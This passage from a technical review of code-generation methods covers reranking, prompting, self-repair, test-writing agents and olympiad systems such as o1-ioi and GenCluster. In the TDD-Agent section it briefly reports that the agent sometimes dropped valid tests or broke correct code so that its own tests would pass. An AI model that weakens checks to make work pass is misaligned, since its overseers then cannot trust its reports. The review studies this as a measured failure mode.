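### How strict the verifier should be

When a verifier scores programs, the user also has to decide how high a score is enough. Iyengar studied this on 492 SWE-bench Verified issues, using 22 attempts at each by a coding agent with a 32-billion-parameter model. Another model read each proposed fix without running it and estimated the probability that it was correct. The system returned a random fix from those that scored above a chosen threshold. If none did, the result counted as a failure.

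With only one attempt per issue, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and there was no other attempt to use instead. SPLIT accepted every fix with one attempt, used a low threshold with two, and was stricter from four attempts onwards. Averaged over different numbers of attempts, it came within 0.33 points of the best threshold, while always using 0.5 lost 2.62 points and accepting every fix lost 3.58.

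This worked only when SPLIT allowed the verifier's error rates to differ between issues. The verifier was more lenient on easy issues, and a version of SPLIT that used the same error rates for every issue lost 2.36 points, almost as much as the fixed threshold did.

With two or more attempts, returning the highest-scoring fix worked better than any threshold. With 16 attempts, the share of issues it resolved was 4.4 percentage points higher than with the best threshold. It always returns a fix, which is an advantage when a wrong fix counts no worse than no fix. A threshold is still useful when a wrong fix does more harm than no fix, because it lets the system return nothing.

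## Experiments that combine reranking with prompting and repair

Extra model calls can be used for prompting and repair as well as for more candidates and stricter checks. A better prompt may make each candidate more likely to be correct, and the model may be able to repair a program after seeing how it failed. Both can raise accuracy without any ranking, so it matters how much they add to a system that already reranks. A complete experiment would report four results for the same model and tasks: the plain prompt, the better prompt or repair alone, reranking alone, and the combination. Few studies report all four, and fewer give each option the same number of model calls.

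### When gains overlap and when they multiply

The table gives rough estimates, from Iyengar's formula for the precision ceiling, of the success rate that selection approaches with many candidates. The estimates are for the earlier verifier, which accepts 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, and a better prompt that raises the share of correct candidates by ten percentage points.

| Correct candidates, plain prompt | Correct candidates, better prompt | Selected, plain prompt | Selected, better prompt |
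|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 33% | 63% |
| 30% | 40% | 80% | 86% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

How much a better prompt adds to reranking depends on the benchmark. On the easiest task, reranking already finds a correct program almost every time, so the better prompt adds one point instead of ten. On the hardest task, the prompt adds 29 points because it makes correct programs common enough for an imperfect verifier to pick them out.

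The calculation assumes that the verifier's error rates stay the same. Repair tends to change them, especially when it uses the same tests as the selection. Suppose that 30 of 100 candidates are correct, and that a public test rejects 60 of the 70 wrong ones. Of the 40 that pass, 75% are correct. The model then tries to repair the 60 that failed. Of these, 20 become correct, 30 pass the test but are still wrong, and 10 still fail. The pool now has 20 more correct programs, but only 50 of the 90 that pass (56%) are correct, so a system that picks a passing program at random does worse after the repair. To benefit from the extra correct programs, it needs evidence that the repair step has not used.

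### Prompts that improve each sample

Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write its reasoning in ordinary language before the code. *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed an outline closer to a program. The outline starts with the inputs and outputs, then describes the solution using steps, branches and loops. The model turns the outline into code in a second call, whose prompt warns that the outline may contain errors.

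They sampled 20 programs per task from the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. The last three prompts in the table each contained three worked examples.

| Prompt | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@5 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49.73% | 71.54% | 37.07% | 48.58% |
| Examples only | 52.47% | 74.10% | 40.00% | 53.13% |
| Chain-of-thought | 53.29% | 75.52% | 41.83% | 54.57% |
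| Structured chain-of-thought | 60.64% | 77.32% | 46.98% | 58.36% |

On HumanEval, the structured outline beat ordinary chain-of-thought by 7.4 points with one attempt but only 1.8 with five. The simpler prompt would also have solved most of the tasks the outline helped with within a few tries, and a good selector could have picked out those solutions without the new prompt. On MBPP, the lead shrank less, from 5.2 points to 3.8, so the outline also helped the model solve tasks that it otherwise kept failing.

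Li, Li and colleagues also combined the outline with CodeT on MBPP. Adding CodeT to ChatGPT raised accuracy, and adding the structured prompt raised it again, so the two methods are at least partly complementary. However, the comparison doesn't equalise the number of calls, since each structured program takes two calls instead of one.

The advantage of structured outlines has not lasted. *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares similar prompts on newer models, using 224 LeetCode problems from LiveCodeBench. It samples ten programs per problem and reports the average success rate of a single program.

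| Prompt | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (one-shot) | 53.08% | 45.40% | 39.60% |
| Chain-of-thought | 67.41% | 67.46% | 42.99% |
| Structured chain-of-thought | 66.83% | 64.20% | 40.80% |
| Plan the subtasks first | 68.17% | 66.70% | 42.68% |
| State the intention first | 68.48% | 62.23% | 41.88% |
| Write tests first | 70.04% | 67.86% | 44.87% |

Ordinary chain-of-thought now beat the structured version on all three models. For two of the models, almost any request to think first added at least 13 points, and the differences among the requests were much smaller. Part of that gain may only make up for reasoning that the researchers had switched off by running GPT-5 mini at its minimal reasoning setting.

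The best prompt had the model write tests before the program, though the tests were never run. When Yu and colleagues removed only that instruction, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points. Writing tests may help because it makes the model specify the expected behaviour first. But if a CodeT-style system used those tests to rank programs from the same answer, the tests would be less independent of the programs, because both would come from a single reading of the task.

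### Prompts with retrieved code

A system can also search a library for relevant code and add it to the prompt. In *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs*, Seddik, Seddik and colleagues (2026) built such a library from 115,000 Python functions. They split each function into nested blocks, such as loops and conditions, so a search could return one relevant block instead of a whole function.

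Their unusually simple reranker pools one greedy program from the plain prompt with one from each of several retrieval methods, and discards programs that don't parse or that crash when run. It then returns the remaining program whose embedding, a numerical summary of its text, is most similar to the task's. It never compares an output with an expected one. The table shows averages for five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and four commercial ones: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.

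| Program returned | Open, HumanEval | Open, MBPP | Commercial, HumanEval | Commercial, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 49.0% | 45.4% | 86.6% | 76.6% |
| Prompt with a retrieved block | 55.0% | 48.2% | 83.8% | 76.3% |
| Reranked pool | 59.8% | 60.6% | 86.7% | 77.6% |
| Coverage of the pool | 69.8% | 63.0% | 94.7% | 81.4% |

For the open models, retrieval alone added 6.0 and 2.8 points, and pooling and reranking added another 4.8 and 12.4. There is no result for reranking without retrieval. The pool for an open model took six calls and a single prompt took one, so six samples from the plain prompt might have produced much of the same gain. On MBPP, the reranker returned a correct program for about 96% of the tasks where the pool contained one, which is surprisingly high for a method that doesn't check outputs.

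Retrieved code can also lower accuracy. With a block from the library in its prompt, DeepSeek-Coder-7B's accuracy on MBPP fell from 56% to 47%, but reranking the pool raised it to 65%. Reranking compensated for the bad prompt in this case because the pool also included programs written without the block.

Stronger models gained almost nothing from reranking. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 96.3% of HumanEval with the plain prompt and 95.7% after reranking, even though its pool contained a correct program for every task. GPT-5 also lost accuracy in the Verilog experiments. With so few errors left, a selector has many more chances to discard a correct program than to replace a wrong one.

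### Prompts that make candidates more varied

The better prompts described above aim to raise pass@1. Prompts can also aim to raise coverage by making candidates fail in different ways, so that reranking has a correct program to choose on more problems. In Seddik and colleagues' experiments with CodeLlama-7B, for example, block retrieval solved 16 HumanEval problems that neither the plain prompt nor another retrieval method solved. The other retrieval method solved 12 that both block retrieval and the plain prompt missed.

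Another way to vary the candidates is to vary the plan. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes PlanSearch, which uses a prompt with examples to extract a high-level plan from the problem and then uses the plan to guide the code. Varying the plan is more likely to produce different algorithms than sampling the same prompt at a higher temperature, which may only change variable names or the kind of loop.

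Parsel breaks a task into smaller functions, samples several versions of each, and searches for a combination that passes tests. The tests can be generated, as in CodeT. If a task has three functions and the model writes ten versions of each, those 30 short programs yield 1,000 combinations. Running them takes computing time but no further model calls. The combinations are far from independent, though. A mistake in the decomposition affects all 1,000, and if no version of one function is correct, every combination is wrong. CodeChain, which the survey also describes, breaks programs into parts too, but it picks representative parts from programs that look correct and has the model use them to revise its solution.

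MPSC (multi-perspective self-consistency), which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the model write specifications as well as programs and tests. Specifications are conditions that any correct answer must meet. For a sorting function, a specification might require that the output contain the same elements as the input and that no element be smaller than the one before it. Such a condition can rule out a wrong output even when the right one is unknown. MPSC favours programs that agree with the specifications and the tests. The same model writes all three, so this method can also fail if they share a misreading of the problem.

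Varying the prompt doesn't always help. In *S\**, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave each sample a different solved example and measured coverage on medium-difficulty LiveCodeBench problems. Examples worded like the task usually did no better than no examples. Examples that used the same technique as the task, such as dynamic programming, raised the coverage of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with eight or more samples and of the 32B version with four or more, but made little difference for GPT-4o mini. In DiffCodeGen's experiments, 18 rewordings of a prompt worked about as well as 18 samples from the original.

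### Repair with tests the model wrote

In self-debugging, a system runs a program, shows the model what went wrong and has it write a new version. If the task comes without tests, the model has to write those too. Reranking can still pick a correct program when a few tests are wrong, but during repair a single wrong test can prompt the model to change a correct program.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured the damage with four models from 2024. Each model wrote one program and ten tests per task at temperature zero, then had up to two rounds of repair, stopping once its program passed every test. The researchers compared three kinds of feedback:

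- a verdict, which says only that the program failed;
- details, which give the failing input, the expected output and the actual one;
- a trace, which gives the values of the variables as the program runs on a test input, with no expected output and no verdict.

The table shows accuracy on HumanEval+ after two rounds. The second column uses the benchmark's own tests, which a real user would not have.

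| Model | First program | Benchmark's tests, details | Own tests, details | Own tests, verdict | Own inputs, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 69.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 79.3% | 82.3% |

Every model improved when it was given reliable tests but got worse when it used its own. Details of the failed tests did more harm than a bare pass-or-fail verdict, because a wrong expected output gives the model a specific wrong answer to aim for. With only a verdict, the model can still treat the program as correct.

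On HumanEval, 85% to 90% of the tests' expected outputs were correct. But only 45% to 59% of tasks had all their expected outputs correct, so on roughly half the tasks even a correct program would have failed at least one test and gone to repair.

On 450 LiveCodeBench problems, where more of the first programs were wrong, a failed test more often meant that the program was actually wrong. GPT-4o improved from 46.0% to 49.1% with verdicts and to 48.0% with details. The other three models gained nothing from verdicts, and details lowered their scores by 2.4 to 6.5 points. Traces raised all four models' scores by only 0.5 to 1.6 points, and the smallest gain amounts to two or three problems.

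Chen, Tao and colleagues did not compare repair with sampling. One task could take four calls: one for the program, one for the tests and two for repairs. We don't know whether using the two repair calls to sample more candidates, ranked by the same imperfect tests, would have produced more correct programs.

### Repairing before or after the choice

A system with a pool of candidates and a repair step can repair only the program it selects, or repair the whole pool and then select. Li, Fernandes and colleagues compared the two in their 2025 study of ranking rules, with 50 candidates per task. The model repaired programs using feedback from the public tests. To select a program, the system discarded candidates that failed those tests and ranked the rest by the soft form of MBR-exec on generated inputs.

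| Model and benchmark | Rank only | Repair the chosen program | Repair all 50, then rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, HumanEval+ | 64.2% | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B, MBPP+ | 61.6% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, HumanEval+ | 88.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, MBPP+ | 79.2% | 79.3% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, LiveCodeBench | 40.8% | 39.9% | 41.1% |

Repairing the chosen program had almost no effect. That program had usually passed the public tests already, so the model had no failure to work from. Repairing the whole pool changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.9 points and could take up to 50 further calls. The study does not compare this with sampling 100 fresh candidates, which would take about as many calls.

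Repair raised coverage, mostly in the first of three rounds. Li, Fernandes and colleagues suspect that repaired programs end up close to the one the model would write at temperature zero. If so, repair removes some of the variety that a high temperature was meant to create. They conclude that varied candidates deserve more attention than self-improvement.

Repair can help more when the selector has better test inputs. When the system compared outputs on inputs from the grading tests, repairing the candidate programs raised CodeLlama-13B's score on LiveCodeBench from 40.6% to 46.8% and CodeLlama-34B's from 44.0% to 48.1%. DeepSeek-Coder-33B started at 55.9% and did not improve.

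### S*: repair, then comparison in pairs

S* combines both steps, and uses new evidence for the final choice:

1. The model writes 16 programs at a temperature of 0.7.
2. The system runs each one on the public tests. If it fails, the model sees the output or error message and revises it, for up to two rounds.
3. A model writes some test inputs, and the system groups programs that give the same outputs.
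4. For each pair of groups, the system takes one program from each. A model writes inputs meant to separate the two, the system runs both programs on them, and the model picks the better program after seeing the outputs.
5. The system returns a random program from the group with the most wins.

In the vowel-counting example from earlier, a useful input for the fourth step would be "Anna", for which one program returns 2 and another 1. S* only needs the model to pick the right output from these two, which is usually easier than predicting it in advance, as CodeT requires. However, the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of groups. Six groups make 15 pairs, and each pair needs model calls for both the inputs and the decision.

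Li, Cao and colleagues compared S*, which combines sampling and repair, with methods that use only one of the two, on 511 LiveCodeBench problems. The voting method samples 16 programs and picks one from the largest group with matching outputs. The debugging method repairs a single program for up to two rounds.

| Model | One attempt | Voting alone | Debugging alone | S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 1.2% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 10.9% |
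| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 7.0% | 11.0% | 9.4% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 18.4% | 25.2% | 27.8% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 29.4% | 40.5% | 39.9% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 44.8% | 50.8% | 51.5% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 47.4% | 55.9% | 59.5% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 46.6% | 51.7% | 61.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.4% | 58.7% | 58.4% | 73.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63.2% | 68.1% | 66.2% | 82.8% |
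| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1% | 75.8% | 70.1% | 85.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 62.1% | 67.3% | 59.3% | 76.3% |
| o1-mini | 76.5% | 81.6% | 79.9% | 85.3% |

For all 12 models, S* gained more than the sum of the gains from voting alone and debugging alone. With the 7B Qwen model, for example, voting added 11.1 points, debugging 10.5 and S* 25.0. The difference was small for o1-mini, the strongest model, where S* added 8.8 points and the two separate gains summed to 8.5. Small models with S* could therefore overtake much larger ones. The 7B model with S* beat a single attempt by the 32B model.

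The comparison doesn't prove that repair and selection strengthen each other, because S* had two other advantages. It could use up to 48 calls to write and revise programs, plus more for selection, while voting used 16 calls to write programs and debugging used at most three. It also used the public tests, which voting did not. A fairer baseline would have sampled 48 programs and discarded those that failed the public tests before voting.

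Public tests seem to matter a great deal. He and colleagues tested SkyCoder, a version of S* without public tests or the repairs that depend on them. On the same release of LiveCodeBench, SkyCoder gained only 6.8 points over a single attempt by GPT-4o mini, while the full S* gained 20.4.

GPT-4o mini did the repairs for the reasoning models in the table, which work through a problem at length before answering. Debugging alone lowered QwQ's accuracy from 62.1% to 59.3%, possibly because a weaker model was revising its programs. Some later reasoning models test their own code before they answer, so a single call may already include a repair loop.

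On CodeContests, S* raised the share of problems solved from 9.1% to 23.0% with GPT-4o mini and from 32.7% to 48.5% with o1-mini. A perfect selector would have reached 28.5% and 58.2% with the same pools of repaired programs. S* thus chose a correct program on more than 80% of the problems where the pool contained one. Most of its failures were on problems for which no program in the pool was correct.

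### What each part of S* contributes

Li, Cao and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a separate set of newer LiveCodeBench problems, with eight samples per problem. To isolate the final selection step, they compared four rules for choosing a program after debugging. All four rules first discarded programs that failed the public tests. GPT-4o mini generated the additional tests and inputs.

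| Selection after debugging | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any program that passes the public tests | 42.3% | 54.6% | 54.1% | 64.3% |
| Most generated tests passed | 42.3% | 57.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| A model compares the code in pairs | 42.3% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 68.6% |
| S*, with inputs written to separate each pair | 44.5% | 58.3% | 57.3% | 69.7% |

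The S* rule was best for every model, but it beat picking a passing program at random by only 3.6 points on average, so the samples, repairs and public tests must account for most of the overall gain. The researchers also conclude that generated tests don't help, based on a reported average of 53.1%. The four figures in that row actually average 55.3%, which is 1.5 points better than using the public tests alone and almost equal to comparing the code in pairs. S* still leads both generated tests and pairwise comparison by about two points, based on a single run.

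The debugging experiments support using only a few rounds, since gains levelled off after two or three. Adding generated tests to the public ones brought no consistent improvement. With eight samples, two rounds raised QwQ's score from 72.6% to 74.2%. The 74.2% appears to measure coverage, since it is higher than any selector's score with the same model.

### Agents that revise tests and code together

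One remedy for wrong tests that mislead repair is to let the model repair the tests too. TDD-Agent, by Yu and colleagues, does this when writing functions for existing projects. An agent is a model that uses tools over many calls, here to search files, read code and run tests. TDD-Agent first writes tests for the missing function, then the function itself. After each test run, it can change either or both, for up to ten rounds, and it can stop early. It has no access to the project's own tests, which are used to grade the result.

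Yu and colleagues used 455 functions from eight Python projects in the RepoEval benchmark. They mainly compared their method with mini-SWE-agent, a general-purpose agent that works through a command line.

| Method | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, with the code in the same file | 44.84% | 39.34% | 32.75% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 61.31% | 84.18% | 52.97% |
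| TDD-Agent without tests or revision | 68.35% | 73.63% | 52.97% |
| TDD-Agent, five rounds | 77.36% | 88.13% | 58.46% |
| TDD-Agent, ten rounds | 78.24% | 90.77% | 59.34% |

With GPT-5 mini, the version without tests beat mini-SWE-agent by seven points, so some of TDD-Agent's lead there does not come from testing. The full system scored 6 to 17 points higher than that version. Three partial versions helped less: one revised the code without any tests, one kept the first tests fixed, and one stopped after a single round. The best of these trailed the full system by 6.2 points with GPT-5 mini, 9.2 with DeepSeek and 2.0 with Qwen.

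This is one of the few comparisons at similar cost. With five rounds, TDD-Agent used 4% more input tokens than mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini, 10% more with Qwen and 7% fewer with DeepSeek. It generated 23% to 52% more output tokens, but these were a small part of the total. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, TDD-Agent's overall cost ranged from 3% less than mini-SWE-agent's to 12% more. Most of the improvement came by the sixth or seventh round.

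The tests improved along with the code. Yu and colleagues ran each round's tests on the project's original function and on copies of it with small deliberate faults. Over the rounds, the original function passed more of the test sets, and the tests caught more of the faulty copies. DeepSeek improved most. It was also the most cautious, and often kept strengthening its tests after its function had passed them, while Qwen sometimes stopped with tests still failing.

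Revising both the code and the tests creates a new risk, since an agent can make a test pass by weakening it. In fewer than 10% of the failures, the agent either broke correct code to satisfy a wrong test or dropped a valid test to suit wrong code. Far more often, the function passed all of the agent's tests but failed the project's, because both the code and the agent's tests missed something the function had to do.

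More rounds can't fix such a failure, because the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. Several independent runs might fix it if one run's tests cover cases that another's miss. Running every agent's tests on every agent's function would produce a pass matrix that CodeT could use to rank the functions. But the study reports only single runs, so it doesn't measure the benefit of adding reranking to this kind of repair.

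## Results from programming contests

In a programming contest, the organisers choose the problems, grade the programs and limit how many a system can submit, whereas in most experiments on selection the researchers do all this themselves. The contest problems are new, and the organisers keep the tests hidden. A contest therefore tests a whole system, from the model's training to the final choice of program, but gives only one score for all of it.

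Many of the best-documented results come from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly contest for school students. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe its rules in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. Contestants face six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem is divided into subtasks with different input limits, so a program too slow for the largest inputs can still earn some points. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask. About the top twelfth of contestants receive gold medals, the next sixth silver and the next quarter bronze.

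The task is easier under these rules than when a user needs one program, because a wrong submission loses no points and the grader reports a score after each submission, which can guide the next. An IOI score is therefore closer to AlphaCode's n@k measure, with n = 50, than to selected accuracy.

### AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode generated a huge number of programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the public tests, grouped the rest by their outputs, and submitted ten from the largest groups. It did about as well as the median participant on problems from Codeforces. AlphaCode 2 used the same approach in 2023, with stronger models and a trained scoring model to help rank candidates. It solved nearly twice as many problems as AlphaCode and did better than about 85% of participants.

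AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 both needed very large samples. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports up to a million candidates per problem for both, while *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) puts the first AlphaCode at around 100,000. Even at the lower figure, AlphaCode could submit only one candidate in 10,000. AlphaCode 2 used different models as well as a better way of ranking candidates, so its higher contest placing doesn't show how much the better ranking helped.

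### OpenAI's o1-ioi at the 2024 olympiad

For the 2024 IOI, OpenAI took o1, an early reasoning model, trained it further on programming problems and added a selection procedure much like AlphaCode's. The resulting system, o1-ioi, worked as follows:

1. For each subtask, OpenAI prepared a version of the problem with the information about the other subtasks removed, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for it.
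2. The model wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and validators, which are programs that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The system kept 256 inputs that at least 75% of the validators accepted.
3. It ran the candidates on these inputs and put those with identical outputs on all of them into one cluster.
4. It scored each candidate with a trained scoring function, and took account of errors on the generated inputs and failures on the public tests. A cluster's score was the average for its members, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it.
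5. It submitted the best candidate from the best cluster, starting with the hardest subtask and rotating among the subtasks. Once it had solved a subtask, it stopped submitting programs for it.

OpenAI tuned the penalties by simulating the submission process on problems from earlier years. The penalty for repeated submissions uses the grader's rejections of earlier programs, which CodeT never has. If the grader rejects one member of a cluster, the other members are probably wrong too, so the system should try a different cluster next.

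The system could also use the grader's verdict on one subtask to filter candidates for another. For example, if it had solved a subtask with lists of at most 100 numbers and the next subtask allowed 100,000, any correct program for the larger subtask also had to give the right answers on short lists. The system could therefore discard every candidate whose outputs on short lists differed from the accepted program's. The accepted program supplied reliable expected outputs, which a model's own tests often lack.

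In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, placing it in the 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal. Submitting 50 random candidates per problem would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection, the score was 362.14, slightly above the gold threshold of about 360. Selection gained 57 of the roughly 206 points between random choice and near-unlimited submissions, or about 28%. Only the score with 10,000 submissions reached the gold threshold, although Samadi and colleagues write that o1-ioi won gold.

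OpenAI also evaluated the parts of the system separately in simulated Codeforces contests. Under Codeforces ratings, as in chess, a contestant rated 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one of finishing ahead.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail public tests | 2092 | 96th |
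| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8th |

Filtering on the public tests, the simplest step, added 285 points, or 70% of the total gain. The generated inputs, clusters and trained scores together added the other 122. Chen and colleagues similarly found that, with CodeT on CodeContests, one public example helped more than all the generated tests. The filter's large effect is still surprising, since o1-ioi could already run its code while reasoning.

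### o3 and the brute-force check

OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and used no selection procedure designed for contests. OpenAI tested it on the 2024 IOI problems after the event, using a version whose training data ended before the contest. The model wrote 1,024 programs per problem from the full problem statement, without separate prompts for subtasks. OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation, and they scored 395.64 points, well above the gold threshold.

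With o3, some of the checking moved inside the model call. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second, brute-force program that tried every possibility. Such a program is too slow for the contest's large inputs but simple enough to get right. In one example, o3 generated random strings of up to four letters, ran both programs on them and compared the answers. It found no mismatches and kept the fast solution.

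Running a brute-force program is another way to produce expected outputs. Han and colleagues found that outputs from generated programs can make selection worse, because those programs repeat the candidates' mistakes. A brute-force program uses a different algorithm from the fast program, so the two are less likely to share a coding error or a faulty shortcut. They can still share a misreading of the problem, and agreement on tiny inputs doesn't show whether the fast program is fast enough.

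OpenAI concluded that o3's own checks made the hand-built clustering unnecessary. The scores support only the narrower conclusion that o3 could reach a gold-medal score without clustering. o3 also differed from the system that used clustering in training, prompts and number of samples, so the 183-point difference between them doesn't show what clustering would have added to o3.

### GenCluster and the model as judge

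Samadi and colleagues tested selection more directly by applying several ranking rules to one pool of candidates. Their system, GenCluster, uses gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model from 2025. The model wrote 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks of the 2025 IOI. As with o1-ioi, it also wrote input generators and validators, and the system clustered the programs by their outputs on 100 valid inputs. GenCluster removed any cluster whose programs gave an empty output on some input, for example because they crashed.

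GenCluster then ranks the clusters by a tournament:

1. The candidate with the longest reasoning represents its cluster.
2. Each cluster plays ten games against randomly chosen opponents. In each game, gpt-oss-120b compares the two representatives and picks the one it considers better. The order in which they appear is random, because models tend to favour one position.
3. The clusters are ranked by their number of wins.

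The system submits programs from the top clusters, starting with the last subtask, which is usually the hardest. All the rules in the table followed the limit of 50 submissions per problem. The threshold for a gold medal was 438.3 points.

| How the system chose its submissions | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, without clusters | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
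| Clusters with the most common outputs first | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random representative | 406.49 |
| Tournament, ranked by average score from the judge | 441.11 |
| Tournament, ranked by wins (GenCluster) | 446.75 |

In the first row, o3's selection rule, which chooses the candidates with the longest reasoning, did worse than random choice with gpt-oss-120b. Within a cluster, however, choosing the candidate with the longest reasoning as the representative scored 40 points higher than choosing one at random. Samadi and colleagues acknowledge that, across the whole pool, a long answer may just mean that the model was confused.

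The tournament beat the best rule based on agreement by more than 130 points, but it took about 7.3 billion tokens, as many as generating the candidates had (some 37,000 per program). The same tokens could have doubled the number of candidates. GenCluster's score rose from 332.27 with 50 candidates per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000, an average of 17 points per doubling. On that trend, the tournament was a much better use of the tokens than doubling the pool and ranking it by agreement. The result with 5,000 candidates comes from a single run, though, so small differences such as the one between the last two rows mean little.

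### Why agreement fails when correct programs are rare

On HumanEval, ranking by agreement worked well for models that solved at least a third of the tasks in a single attempt. On the olympiad problems, ranking clusters by size was no better than chance. Samadi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problems, which models seldom solve correctly.

Suppose that 25 of 5,000 candidates for a hard subtask are correct and form one cluster. Ten other clusters, with 30 to 600 members each, contain programs that share a mistake, such as the same tempting but invalid shortcut. The correct cluster therefore ranks eleventh by size. If the system divides 50 submissions for a problem among six or seven subtasks, it has about eight for each and never reaches the correct cluster. Eight candidates chosen at random would include a correct one 4% of the time.

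Drawing more candidates wouldn't help, because all the clusters would grow in proportion. CodeT assumes that wrong programs are diverse. That can be true of most wrong programs here and the assumption can still fail, because a few common mistakes can outnumber a very rare correct solution.

When Samadi and colleagues increased the number of test inputs, fewer correct programs were grouped with wrong ones. But the clusters also became smaller and more numerous, which made it harder to decide which to submit programs from.

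Submitting the largest clusters first did work for AlphaCode, even though its correct programs were also rare. One likely reason is that AlphaCode had already filtered its samples on the public tests, which greatly raised the share of correct programs among those it clustered. Neither GenCluster nor the simpler rules in Samadi and colleagues' comparison include this step. Ranking by cluster size might have performed less poorly there with the same filtering.

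A tournament doesn't depend on how common a solution is, because a cluster of 25 programs plays as many games as a cluster of 600. In a hypothetical tournament of 200 clusters, only one is correct, and the judge prefers a correct program to a wrong one 80% of the time. Between two wrong programs, it picks at random. After one game each, about half of the wrong clusters have a win, so even if the correct cluster wins, it ties with about a hundred others. After ten games, it has eight wins on average, and only about 11 wrong clusters have eight or more.

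In the real tournament, the gains largely stopped after ten games. If the judge's errors were independent, 40 games would put the correct cluster first almost every time. The gains would level off early if the judge kept making the same mistake about the same program, which is also why repeated votes can fail to raise the precision ceiling in Iyengar's analysis. The ranking was still imperfect at that point. The best solution was among the top 50 clusters for 35 of the 39 subtasks, but the system could usually try far fewer than 50.

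### Letting the grader guide the next round

GenCluster generates all its candidates before it submits anything. GenCorrect, a method by Ficek and colleagues, instead alternates between generating and submitting over five rounds. In each round, the model writes 200 programs for a problem and the system submits ten. The next prompt includes the best score so far on each subtask and a few of the earlier programs, and instructs the model to work on one subtask it hasn't fully solved.

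The system runs almost no code when choosing its ten programs. After checking that the programs compile, it compares their text and picks ten that differ as much as possible. It then groups every other program with the most similar of the ten. From each group, it chooses one program by simple signs of completeness, such as having input and output code, and submits it to the official grader, which does the real testing.

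Ficek and colleagues tried this with two NVIDIA models on the 2025 IOI problems. Nano-CC has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time, while Ultra-CC has 550 billion and uses 55 billion at a time. The scores are averages.

| Programs submitted per problem | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 291 | 304 |
| Ten chosen from 200 (first round) | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| All 200, ignoring the limit | 461 | 505 |
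| Fifty over five rounds | 468.2 | 502.0 |

In the first round, the text-based choice missed many of the points available in the pools, especially with Ultra-CC, where it scored 161 points fewer than submitting all 200 programs. After five rounds, both models had about as many points as 200 unrestricted submissions would have earned them.

The feedback was less useful on the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contest for university teams. The grader there reports only whether a program passes every test. Over two rounds, Ultra-CC's average rose from 9.0 to 9.6 problems solved out of 12, and then it stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass or fail gives the model too little information, while the IOI's subtask scores show where its programs fall short.

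GenCorrect used about 6,000 candidates for the whole olympiad, while GenCluster used 195,000, and both NVIDIA models scored higher than GenCluster. Some of that difference comes from the models. In Ficek and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b earned 40.7% of the available points on a single attempt, while Nano-CC earned 48.5%. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a related system that also learns from the grader's verdicts, with 40 candidates per round and up to 50 rounds per subtask. It scored 439.28 on the same olympiad, barely above the gold threshold, and could reach 507.66 with up to 5,000 candidates.

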